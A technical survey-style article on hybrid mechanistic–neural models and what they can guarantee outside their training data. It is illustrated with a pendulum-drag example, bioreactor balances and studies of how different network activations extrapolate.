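# Building known equations and rules into neural networks: what is guaranteed outside the training data

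## Hybrid models and what counts as a guarantee

A hybrid model computes its output from a symbolic component, which is an equation, rule or program that a person wrote, and a learned component, usually a neural network, whose parameters are fitted to data. The textbook example is a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow on a feed of nutrients. Engineers can write its mass balances with confidence because whatever enters the tank must leave it, react or accumulate. They have no equally good equation for how fast the cells grow at a given nutrient concentration and temperature. The modeller therefore learns the growth rate from measurements and inserts it into the balances, as Samadi and Schuppert describe in *From Hybrid Mechanistic–Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026).

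Hybrid models predate the current wave of machine learning. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, built a bioreactor model of this kind and reported that it extrapolated much more accurately than a plain network and needed significantly fewer training examples. Thompson and Kramer (1994), in *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, predicted a penicillin fermentation with a simple process model that determined the predictions in regions without data, mass balances that acted as strict constraints, and a network that compensated for the simple model's inaccuracy. Control engineers called these grey-box models. Decades later the approach spread through scientific machine learning, which uses learned models in physics, climate science and engineering. Wang and Yu survey this work in *Physics-Guided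 Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems* (2021). Neuro-symbolic AI is a separate tradition that joins networks to logical rules instead of physical equations. Samadi and Schuppert argue that hybrid models can be rewritten systematically as neuro-symbolic ones.

The appeal of hybrid models has stayed much the same: their known equations still apply outside the training data. It is harder to determine how far this is true of the whole model.

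### Fitted functions and the edge of the data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Given an input x it returns an output f(x; w), where w stands for all the weights. Training is a search for weights that bring the outputs close to the recorded answers y in a set of n examples, typically by making the average squared error small:

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

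Training produces a curve, or a surface in many dimensions, that passes near the data points. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with a small network whose output is a chain of straight segments. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The chain gained hardly any corners, and the extra data mostly improved their positions.

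All of this happens inside the training distribution, meaning the range of inputs the training data came from and how often each kind occurred. Ordinary generalization is accuracy on new inputs from that same source. Dakhmouche and Gorji, in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), define extrapolation as accuracy on inputs outside the region the data came from. For example, in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) trained a network on a reference climate and on one 4 degrees warmer, and it worked in the climates in between. A network trained only on the reference climate failed in much warmer ones.

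Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation ill-posed: without further assumptions it has no unique answer. The reason takes one line of algebra. Suppose f fits the data perfectly at the points x₁, …, xₙ. Then so does

f(x) + c · (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

for any number c whatever, because the added term is zero at every data point. Away from the data it can be as large as one likes.

Simple functions, not only contrived ones, can be hard to tell apart, so preferring a simple function doesn't always settle the choice. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares x² with 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and at x = 1.5 they are 2.25 and 2. At x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144.

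Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how well data from inside the window can distinguish two candidate functions. If the functions differ there by a typical (root-mean-square) amount ε, and the n measurements carry random noise of size σ, no test can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n · ε / 2σ) of picking the correct one, regardless of which it is. Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the limit is about 60% for 100 measurements, little better than guessing, and over 99% for 10,000. More data therefore helps with a given pair, but there is always another pair that agrees more closely, or exactly, inside the window and still differs outside it.

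When two networks fit the training data equally well, the assumptions built into them determine which one is accurate outside it. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the sine function between −π and π and tested it from π to 3π, where its error was 155.9%. The same architecture, given sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, had an error of 0.3%. Both networks fitted the training interval equally well, so the improvement came entirely from knowing that the function repeats. If the function did not repeat, the same assumption would cause a large error. For example, one ninth-degree polynomial nearly matches the sine on the training interval, and the second network's error measured against that polynomial is 99.8%.

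### A pendulum with unknown drag

A pendulum is small enough to work through by hand. Take a weight of 1 kg on a rigid rod 1 metre long, at angle θ from the vertical and moving at speed v. Its motion follows

dv/dt = −9.8 sin θ − drag(v)

The modeller knows the gravity term, −9.8 sin θ, but not the drag. The true drag has size 0.1v² and always opposes the motion. The training data cover speeds up to 2 metres per second, roughly what the weight reaches when released from 37 degrees or less. The case of interest is a release from horizontal, where the weight passes the bottom at about 4 metres per second, about twice the highest speed in the training data.

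Here are four drag laws that agree exactly on all the training data:

| Drag law | At speed 1 | At speed 2 | At speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1v² throughout (the truth) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.1v² up to 2, then the straight line 0.4v − 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.1v² up to 2, then constant | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1v² up to 2, then 0.1v² + 0.2(v − 2)³ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The data contain nothing about the drag at speed 4, so what a trained network predicts there depends on its architecture and training rather than on the actual drag.

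The most direct way to use the known physics is to keep the gravity term as written and let a network N(v) supply the rest:

dv/dt = −9.8 sin θ − N(v)

Wang and Yu give the general form of a hybrid model as a physics-based prediction plus a network's prediction of what the physics missed. The network's part is called the learned correction, or residual, and it can be combined with the physics in several ways. The pull of gravity is now right at every angle, including angles that never occurred in training, but the drag at speed 4 is still undetermined. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, use nearly the same example, a frictionless pendulum equation with a network to model the friction, and state that performance guarantees for hybrid models hold only within the training distribution.

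A modeller who knows something about drag in general, without knowing its size, can restrict the architecture. Drag opposes motion, so write it as v · N(v)². A square is never negative, so this term can only slow the weight down, whatever the weights of the network turn out to be. The consequence for energy follows in two lines. The energy is

E = ½v² + 9.8(1 − cos θ)

and its rate of change, after substituting the equation of motion, is

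dE/dt = v · dv/dt + 9.8 sin θ · v = −v² · N(v)²

which is never positive. The model cannot gain energy at speed 2, at speed 4 or at speed 400 (a simulation that advances in finite steps can still add some through its own arithmetic). But suppose that beyond the data N(v)² simply stays at 0.2, its correct value at speed 2. The drag at speed 4 is then 0.8, half of what it should be.

Projection can also enforce this condition. The network predicts the pendulum's next state freely, and a final step replaces any forbidden prediction with the nearest permitted one. A pendulum released from the horizontal has an energy of 9.8. If the network predicts that the weight passes the bottom at speed 4.6, the predicted energy is about 10.6, which is impossible, and projection reduces the speed to 4.43, where the energy is exactly 9.8. The true speed, with drag, is 4.01. Projection removes only the impossible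 part of the error, because every speed from 0 to 4.43 satisfies the condition.

### Hard and soft constraints

Both the restricted architecture and the projection impose a hard constraint, a condition that the model's construction enforces on every input. A soft constraint is cheaper. The modeller leaves the network free and adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = data error + λ · violation

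For the pendulum, the violation could be the average squared increase in predicted energy from one step to the next, and λ sets how heavily it counts. If training computes this penalty only at the states in the training data, it does not measure violations at speed 4. *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling* (2022) distinguishes hard constraints, which still hold at inference, when the finished model is used, from soft constraints, which are not guaranteed to hold then.

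Some methods appear to impose hard constraints but enforce them only during training. They solve a constrained problem rigorously at each training step, then drop the solver, which requires a lot of computation, once training is over. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out that the network has then learned to comply, and that this learned behavior can fail in use like any other. A guarantee requires the enforcement step to run every time the model does.

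### Property guarantees and error bounds

A hard constraint provides a property guarantee, which is a proof that the output always has some stated property. Most people want a prediction to come with an error bound, which is a proof that the output lies within a stated distance of the truth. The two are easily confused, but an output can have the stated property and still be far from the truth.

A model can conserve energy exactly and still predict the wrong motion. In a vacuum, the pendulum has no drag and its energy is constant. When it is released from the horizontal, its energy is 9.8 both at the top of its swing, where its speed is 0, and at the bottom, where its speed is 4.43. A model that conserves this energy exactly but makes each full swing last 1% too long is a quarter of a swing behind after 25 swings. It then puts the weight at rest at the horizontal when the real weight is passing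 through the bottom. The predicted energy is still exactly right, but the angle is wrong by 90 degrees and the predicted speed is 0 instead of 4.43.

An error bound requires an assumption about the world as well as a proof about the model. Suppose an engineer is sure that air drag never falls as speed rises, and that it never grows by more than 1 for each extra metre per second. If drag is 0.4 at 2 metres per second, it must lie between 0.4 and 2.4 at 4 metres per second, so a model that predicts 1.4 is off by at most 1. This error bound is loose but valid, provided the engineer's two assumptions are true.

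Evidence from climate modeling does not support the "guaranteed improvement in generalization to unknown environments" that Wang and Yu's survey lists among the benefits of physical constraints. In *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020) built a network that takes 304 numbers describing a column of atmosphere and returns 218 describing how convection changes it. The architecture enforced conservation of mass, energy and radiation to machine precision. They tested it, along with unconstrained and softly constrained versions, in the tropics of a simulated world 4 degrees warmer than the training climate. All of them failed to generalize, with errors as large as a fivefold overestimate of how much convection moistens the air. This is less surprising given that the conservation laws amount to four linear equations, which leave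 214 of the 218 outputs to be fitted.

The constraints can still improve accuracy. An earlier paper on the same kind of emulator, *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (Beucler, Rasp and colleagues, 2019), found that the constrained networks did better in the warmer climate than the unconstrained one. But *Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity* (2022) reports that physical constraints did not improve summer predictions by models trained without summer data. Constraints may therefore reduce error, but this has to be tested in each case.

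Guarantees also differ in which property they cover. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of models that predict how machines and batteries wear out, found that "physical consistency" had no shared definition. It could mean obeying a conservation law, predicting wear that never reverses, or merely predicting a battery charge between 0 and 1.

### When the written part is wrong

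All of these guarantees depend on the symbolic component being correct. Many textbooks replace sin θ with θ in the pendulum equation, which is a good approximation for small swings. But it overstates the pull of gravity by about 7% at 37 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees, and a correction that depends only on speed cannot fix this. Such a mismatch between the symbolic component and the real system is called misspecification. Energy conservation is also a misspecification when there is air resistance. If the weight is released from 90 degrees, a model that enforces energy conservation predicts that it will rise to 90 degrees on the far side, while the real weight rises to about 72.

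The same holds for logical rules. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a projection layer that forces a classifier's answers to obey given constraints. In one example, the network gives probability 0.3 to yellow and 0.5 to another colour, and the constraint is that the shape is always yellow. The layer changes these to 0.405 and 0.395, making yellow the more probable answer. The layer enforces the constraint equally reliably whether or not it is true, so it has corrected a mistake if the constraint is true but may have overruled a correct answer if it is false.

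Even a correct rule can produce a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. In NeurASP, a network reads handwritten digits and a logic solver then handles the constraints. *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) credits it with 100% constraint satisfaction, "given perceived inputs". If the network misreads a 3 as an 8, any solution the solver finds will obey every rule but solve the wrong puzzle. Konathala and colleagues warn that such mistakes may go unnoticed because all the outputs look valid.

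## What an ordinary neural network does outside its data

The pendulum's training data don't determine the drag at 4 metres per second, but a trained network still returns a number there. The general shape of the network's output outside the data depends mainly on the kind of unit it uses, and is predictable for the common kinds.

The most common unit is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It multiplies its input by a weight w, adds a constant b (the bias) and replaces any negative result with zero: max(0, wx + b). Its graph is flat on one side of a corner at x = −b/w and a sloping straight line on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds such graphs together, so its own graph is a chain of straight segments with at most one corner per unit. Two units are enough for a rough model of the drag:

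N(v) = 0.1 · max(0, v) + 0.2 · max(0, v − 1)

This matches the true drag, 0.1v², at speeds 0, 1 and 2, and its error between them is at most 0.025. After its last corner, at speed 1, it is a straight line of slope 0.3. It gives 1.0 at speed 4, where the true drag is 1.6, and 2.8 at speed 10, where the true drag is 10.

Adding units reduces the error much more inside the data than outside it. With twenty units, one corner every 0.1 metres per second, the largest error below speed 2 falls a hundredfold, to 0.00025, but the prediction at speed 4 rises only from 1.0 to 1.18. Adding more corners between 0 and 2 can only bring that prediction closer to 1.2, the value at speed 4 of the line tangent to the curve at speed 2.

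The same holds for networks with many layers and many inputs, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains. At any given input, each unit is either on (passing its value along) or off (returning zero). Once the pattern of on and off is fixed, every layer just multiplies and adds, so the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, and each pattern holds on one convex region of the input space, with flat sides and no dents. A straight line outward from the origin cannot re-enter a convex region that it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves, and from that point on the network's output along the line is exactly linear.

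This makes a classifier overconfident far from its training data. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the differences between scores into probabilities. Suppose two classes start with equal scores, and one score grows by 3 per unit of distance while the other grows by 2. The first class then has a probability of 73% after one unit and 99.3% after five. Hein and colleagues prove that in almost every direction the probability of some class approaches 100%, unless the scores of two classes grow in exactly the same way. The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded.

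### How soon the straight line begins

The counting argument does not show where the last corner is. A unit that has its corner at speed 3 and outputs zero at all lower speeds does not affect the errors on the pendulum's training data, so reducing those errors does not remove it. A network's output could in principle bend many times just beyond the data before it straightened out.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that under certain conditions training produces something much simpler. Their Theorem 1 concerns a two-layer ReLU network that minimizes squared error in the kernel regime, an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and takes infinitely small training steps. In that limit, training is equivalent to kernel regression, an older method whose solution has an explicit formula. Take a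 direction u, go a distance t along it from the origin, and measure the slope over a further step h:

[f((t + h)u) − f(tu)] / h

As t grows, this slope approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. A distance of order 1/ε is enough to bring the slope within ε of that constant. The slope settles because a unit is on only when t(w · u) + b is positive, and at large t the bias b rarely changes the sign of that sum, so few units switch as the input moves further out.

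Xu and colleagues stress that their result does not follow from the finite number of linear regions. The counting argument applies to every finite ReLU network, however it was trained, but does not give the distance at which the network becomes linear. Their theorem does give a rate of approach to linearity, but only for the idealized network. Their experiments provide some evidence about real networks. When they fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions just outside the training range, the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation, across a range of depths, widths and learning rates. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) later extended the theorem to any number of layers, still in the kernel regime.

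### Other units, other tails

Some networks use units other than ReLU. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks, each with a single layer of 64 units, on x² between −3 and 3, and examined their predictions outside that interval. All three fitted the function almost exactly within the interval.

The ReLU network continued in a straight line. The tangent to x² at x = 3 is 6x − 9. At x = 6 this line gives 27, but the true value is 36, and the gap grows without limit as x increases.

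Sigmoid units have S-shaped graphs that level off on both sides. As x moves beyond the training range, the units level off one after another, and so does the network's output. In this network, the output levelled off near 20 at one end and 23 at the other, rather than at 9, the value at the edge of the data, because some units were still rising at that edge.

The third network used GELU units, which are standard in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A GELU unit computes x · Φ(x), with Φ again the cumulative normal curve. It approaches a straight line on the right and zero on the left, so one might expect a GELU network to grow on one side and flatten on the other. The trained network grew on both. A unit with a negative input weight is a mirror image, flat on the right and sloping on the left, and the sum of a matched pair is

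x · Φ(x) − x · Φ(−x) = x · (2Φ(x) − 1)

which approaches |x| in both directions. Of the 64 units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, and together they gave slopes of 5.50 on the far right and −5.93 on the far left. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. Rocha and colleagues repeated the experiment with other widths and random starts, and 14 of 15 networks diverged on both sides. The exception, the worst fit among the networks of its width, had only positive input weights and so went flat on the left. Yet between −6 and 6 the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the other two, so a test just outside the data would have made it look like the best extrapolator.

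Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that when a network has one input and S-shaped units (sigmoid or tanh), its output approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval. The speed depends on the fitted weights.

A network that levels off outside its data can be more accurate than one that keeps rising. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) reports on three networks trained to predict how far a loaded soil sinks over time, using data from the first two years. All three fitted those years to within about 3 mm. By year 10, the ReLU network predicted a settlement of about 290 mm, which was 190 mm too much. The tanh and sigmoid networks flattened too early, but real settlement also flattens, and their typical error from year 2 to year 10 was 32 mm, compared with 104 mm for ReLU. Their error was smaller because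 their default shape happened to resemble the settlement curve, not because they had learned the law of settlement any better.

### Drift toward a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that when networks take high-dimensional inputs, such as images or text, their predictions tend to drift toward one fixed value as the inputs become less like the training data. That value is close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. With squared error, the best such prediction is the average training answer, and for an ordinary classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, three training objectives, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

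Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Training aligns each layer's weights with a small set of directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the biases, which do not vary with the input. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the network's output closely matched the best constant. Some of the networks also predicted their own margin of error, which grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the drift is not simply a shrinking of all outputs.

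A designer can use this. Kang and colleagues set up an image task with ten classes in which a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong label loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. Choosing a class blindly earns 0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 4 = −3.5 points on average. A network trained to predict the points for each choice therefore drifts toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. It abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images has no such fallback and kept choosing classes.

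The drift is a tendency with exceptions. It did not occur for images that an attacker had altered to mislead the network, or for noisy photographs in a network that estimated age from faces. Blurring the photographs moved that network's estimates toward the constant, but speckled noise raised them, possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

These findings seem to conflict with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, in which confidence rises far from the data, but the two concern different kinds of distance. The theorem applies when an input is scaled up without limit. Kang and colleagues rotated images, blurred them or replaced photographs with sketches, which leaves the pixel values in their usual range. Rocha and colleagues accordingly limit their claim of divergence to networks that predict an unbounded quantity and have no normalization layers, which rescale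 the signals inside a network.

The learned part of a simple hybrid model often fits that description. The pendulum's drag network, for example, takes one number and returns another. Drifting to a constant would not improve its predictions anyway. If the training speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the average drag in the data is 0.13, less than a tenth of the true value at speed 4. A straight-line continuation gives 1.2, which is closer. Rocha and colleagues add that people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a line that continues to obviously extreme values.

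### When the continuation is right

A ReLU network can also be exactly right at any distance from its training data. For example, a network of two units can represent |x| exactly, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers this function and extrapolates with essentially no error. They distinguish two conditions for such success. Representability means that the network can express the true function exactly. Observability means that the training data determine which of the functions it can express is the true one.

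A network that can represent a function won't necessarily learn it outside the training interval. Between 1 and 3, for example, |x| and x are the same function. A network trained on that interval can still represent |x|, but its data don't include the corner at zero, and if it continues its line, it returns −5 at x = −5 instead of 5. A big enough ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, because the sawtooth consists of straight pieces, but a network trained on three of the teeth does not produce the other forty-seven.

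The second condition can fail even when the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough data and the data extend in every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to positive values, or held one input fixed, the error outside the data was much larger. Ordinary linear regression with d inputs and no constant term needs only d linearly independent examples to determine the function, whereas the exact result for the network uses 2d, one on each side of the origin along every axis. The network can bend at the origin, so data on one side do not determine the slope on the other.

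Changing a network's units changes which functions it can represent. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolate tanh well if the training range is wide enough, and that networks whose units square their input extrapolate quadratics. Quadratic extrapolation worked with two layers but failed with four, because additional squaring layers produce polynomials of higher degree, so more functions could fit the training data. Wu and colleagues studied networks that multiply the outputs of their units together. These networks continue as polynomials outside the training data, and in the kernel regime the simplest of them recovers a quadratic exactly from 2d well-chosen points.

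Choosing units that resemble the target function does not, however, guarantee accurate extrapolation. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on sin(x² + y²) at distances from 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances up to 4. Networks with sine units had training errors 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's. At the new distances, their errors were 1.10 to 1.31, about half the ReLU network's 2.33. But the function never exceeds 1, so neither kind of network was useful there. One of the networks that fit the training data most closely was also among the worst at extrapolating.

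Dakhmouche and Gorji make a related argument about the variety of a model's building blocks. If all the blocks obey the same linear differential equation, as sin x and cos x both obey y″ + y = 0, then every weighted sum of them obeys it too. A model built from sin x and cos x can therefore produce only waves of that one frequency. Some smooth functions will match the data arbitrarily closely and still be arbitrarily far from everything the model can produce. To test more varied blocks, they added together sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. Compared with a standard network, the mean squared error outside the data fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic. On tanh, where the standard network's levelling off was already correct, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. The gains must also be limited in range, because Dakhmouche and Gorji's own theorem shows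 that each subnetwork approaches a constant, and so the sum does too.

Pretraining on other data can also give a model a preference. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, one stretch of a sine wave. Its continuation was off by 8.9%, far less than that of their network trained from scratch. When they gave it the nearly identical stretch of the ninth-degree polynomial, it again produced something close to a sine wave, off by 9.5% from the sine and 99.8% from the polynomial that had generated the data. Pretraining had biased it toward repetition, which suited the sine wave but not the polynomial.

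### Motion in a region without data

Observability is harder to achieve when the network has to learn how a system moves. A ball rolling with friction over a landscape with two valleys comes to rest in one or the other, depending on where it starts. The set of starting points that lead to a given resting state is that state's basin of attraction. Recordings from one valley may contain no sign of the other, however long and precise they are.

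*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves this formally. It calls a problem strictly learnable if every model that is perfect on the observed basins is also perfect on the rest. The problem is not strictly learnable for models flexible enough to express any smooth law of motion, because infinitely many such laws reproduce the observed basin perfectly and are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount. If the modeller supplies a short list of possible terms that includes all the right ones, one recorded path in one basin is normally enough to make the problem strictly learnable. The exception is a path that itself satisfies an equation made from those terms. For example, x² + y² − 1 is always zero on the circle x² + y² = 1, so adding any multiple of it to the law of motion leaves that path unchanged.

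Göring and colleagues experimented with the Duffing oscillator, a standard equation that behaves like the ball with two valleys. They trained each of three widely used kinds of model fifty times on four paths from one basin. The models reproduced the training paths, but none of the three kinds generalized properly to the other basin. More data from the same basin did not help, but data from both basins quickly did.

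The same architectures can represent both valleys, as training on both confirms. So Göring and colleagues started from 20 networks that already had both right and continued training them on one valley alone. The error in that valley barely changed, while the error in the other rose about twentyfold. Part of the explanation is that the correct weights sit at a saddle point of the training error, which is a low point in some directions but not in others. Without data from the second valley, there are more directions in which training can move the weights away from that point. The usual random starting weights also make a one-valley solution more likely. In the recurrent networks that Göring and colleagues examined, those weights typically gave a system with a single resting point, and fitting data from only one valley does not require a second.

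## Adding a learned correction to known equations

A modeller can add a network to known equations in several places, and the choice of place affects how much of the physics in those equations a bad network output can override.

### Where the network goes

The parallel form adds the network to the known law of motion:

dx/dt = f(x) + N(x)

Here x is the state of the system (for the pendulum, its angle and speed), f is the part the modeller wrote, and N is the learned correction. If f is correct and fixed, training moves N toward the missing term wherever there are data. Outside the data, N can take any value, including one that cancels f. For example, a correction that depends on both angle and speed could return 9.8 sin θ at large angles, cancelling the gravity term. A correction that depends on speed alone can't do this, because at a given speed it returns the same value at every angle.

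The serial form puts the network inside the equation, where it supplies a quantity that the modeller cannot write down. The bioreactor's growth rate is an example. Let X be the concentration of cells and S the concentration of nutrient. Liquid flows through the tank at rate D, the feed contains nutrient at concentration F, and each gram of nutrient consumed yields Y grams of cells. With a learned growth rate μ, the balances are

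dX/dt = μX − DX

dS/dt = D(F − S) − μX/Y

Multiply the second equation by Y and add it to the first. The growth terms cancel, and the total T = X + YS obeys

dT/dt = D(YF − T)

The growth rate cancels out, so if the feed contains 10 grams of nutrient per litre and Y is 0.5, the total settles at 5 grams per litre whatever the network returns. But the network still controls how the total divides between cells and nutrient. If its growth rate stays high after the nutrient has run out, the predicted nutrient concentration can become negative. In a parallel model with a separate correction in each balance, the network could change the total as well. Modellers often call both forms universal differential equations.

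Output correction changes the equation's solution but not the equation itself. A solver, a program that advances the state in small time steps, makes a prediction from the known physics, and the network adds a correction to it. The correction can override any property of the solver's answer, so the sum may not conserve mass even if the solver does so exactly. In *One-Step Evolution for Long-Time Extrapolation* (2026), the solver takes one approximate step that needs little compute, and the network adds a scaled correction. The method then projects the result onto physical constraints and starts the next step from there.

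Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, prefer to let the physical model run on its own and correct only its final output, so that the physical model remains useful by itself. But a small omission in the physics can then require a large correction. For example, a frictionless pendulum model swings to the same height forever. By the time drag has nearly stopped the real pendulum, the correction has to cancel an entire swing, even though the drag was small at every moment. Kuang and Lin also describe models in which the physical prediction is just one of the network's inputs, so the network's output may not depend on the physics at all.

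Physics-informed neural networks are different because they don't compute the known equation when they make a prediction. The network represents the solution itself, and the equation enters only as a soft constraint (*Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, 2025). *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) shows how this can fail. Its network learned the motion of a damped spring from time 0 to time 1 with an error of 1.13%, but from time 1 to time 2, the average squared violation of the spring equation rose from about 200 to about 132,000.

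### Training on derivatives or through a solver

One way to train a parallel correction is to compute the error in the known equation's prediction and fit the network to that error. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) does this for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The training target is the measured acceleration minus the acceleration the known equations predict. This is ordinary regression and needs no solver, but it needs accurate derivatives.

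Derivatives are hard to get from noisy measurements. Suppose an instrument records the pendulum's speed every 0.1 seconds with a typical error of 0.01 metres per second. The difference between two successive readings, divided by 0.1, gives an acceleration with a typical error of

√2 × 0.01 / 0.1 ≈ 0.14

which is larger than the drag at speed 1.

The alternative is to train through the solver. Starting from a recorded state, the solver advances the full hybrid equation to predict a trajectory. The training program compares this with the recorded trajectory and uses the chain rule to trace the error back through every solver step to the network's weights. This method doesn't require acceleration estimates, and the effect of the drag builds up over time, so a drag of 0.1 acting for a second changes the speed by about 0.1, ten times the measurement error. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the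 Real World* (2026) uses the shortest version, in which the solver takes a single step and the loss is the error in the next state.

Long trajectories make this kind of training harder, because an early error affects everything after it. *Curriculum Multiple Shooting for Robust Training of Neural and Universal Differential Equations* (2026) addresses this by starting with easier versions of the task and dividing a long record into shorter segments. It also warns that the network can "cannibalise" the known equations when both are fitted together. Wang and Yu describe an alternative that first fits the equation's own parameters, then trains the network on what the equation doesn't explain.

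Neither method is always better. *MetaPhysiCa* (Mouli, Alam and Ribeiro, 2024) found that fitting derivatives made training more stable and predictions more accurate, both inside and outside the training range.

### The error that exact physics leaves

Suppose the true law of motion is f(x) + r(x), where f is the known term and r is the remainder that the network has to learn. Subtract the truth from the parallel model:

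[f(x) + N(x)] − [f(x) + r(x)] = N(x) − r(x)

The known term f cancels when the true equation is subtracted from the model, so the model's error in the rate of change at every state equals the correction's error. Where there is no bound on the correction's error, there is none on the model's error either, however accurate f is. The same argument applies to output correction if r is the difference between the truth and the solver's answer.

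In the pendulum, f is gravity and r is the drag. The training data stop at a speed of 2 metres per second, beyond which a ReLU network's correction would roughly follow the tangent, 0.4v − 0.4. If someone pushes the pendulum so that it passes the bottom at 6 metres per second, the correction predicts a drag of 2.0, while the true drag is 0.1 × 6² = 3.6. The predicted acceleration is wrong by 1.6, even though the gravity term is exact.

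The real pendulum rises to about 115 degrees, and the hybrid with the tangent correction predicts 123. It would have predicted 138 if the correction had stayed constant at 0.4 beyond the data, and 147 with no drag. The prediction of 123 is useful here only because the tangent happens to be fairly close to the real drag.

Even when an assumption about the drag limits the error in the rate of change, it gives only a loose bound on the predicted state. If the error in the rate of change never exceeds ε, and the true law changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, then the error in the state after time t is at most

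ε(e^(Lt) − 1)/L

For the pendulum, L is about 10 when measured in metres and seconds. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 22 after one second, which is probably far more than the actual error.

A serial version of the same model can do better at speed 6. It computes the drag as k(v) · v², with the sign set to oppose the motion, and the network supplies only the coefficient k. In the data, k is 0.1 at every speed up to 2. If the network still outputs 0.1 at speed 6, the model predicts the correct drag of 3.6, because the v² factor accounts for all the growth. A small error in k still matters, since a k of 0.11 would give 3.96. The v² factor also has to be right. If the true drag were 0.2v, both formulas would give 0.4 at speed 2, but the true drag at speed 6 would be 1.2. A network that kept the coefficient from speed 2 would lead the model to predict 3.6, three times the true value.

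### When the remainder is easier to learn

Known equations can make the network's task easier, though they give no error bound by themselves. The part the network has to learn may be smaller than the full law of motion, so the same percentage error in that part causes a smaller error in the prediction. In *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* (2026), a network learned the air drag on a simulated quadrotor. On test flights, adding this correction to the known equations reduced the typical error in predicted acceleration from 0.603 to 0.173. The test flights came from the same random generator as the training flights, so this is evidence of accuracy only on flights like those in training.

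The remainder may also depend on fewer variables than the full system, so a state outside the training data can still give the network inputs within the range it was trained on. The pendulum's training data cover angles up to 37 degrees. A pendulum at 90 degrees moving at speed 1 is outside the data, but the drag network receives only the speed, which is within the training range. A network that also had to learn gravity might extrapolate along the tangent at 37 degrees, which gives a pull of 13.1 at 90 degrees instead of 9.8. The hybrid gets both gravity and drag right at 90 degrees, provided that drag does not depend on angle.

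A third possibility is that the remainder is smoother. Liang, Long and colleagues (2025) start from this idea in *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning*, where a network adds a correction to the output of a physical model. They assume that the remainder has a smaller Lipschitz constant, which is the largest amount a function can change per unit of change in its input, and that the training loss has a smaller upper limit.

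From these assumptions, Liang and colleagues derive savings in network size and data. To approximate every function with Lipschitz constant L on an interval from a to b, with total error at most ε, the number of straight segments needed is

L(b − a)² / 4ε

rounded up. A remainder with half the Lipschitz constant needs half as many segments. For data, they give a sufficient number of samples

n = (c² / 2ε²) · ln(4/δ)

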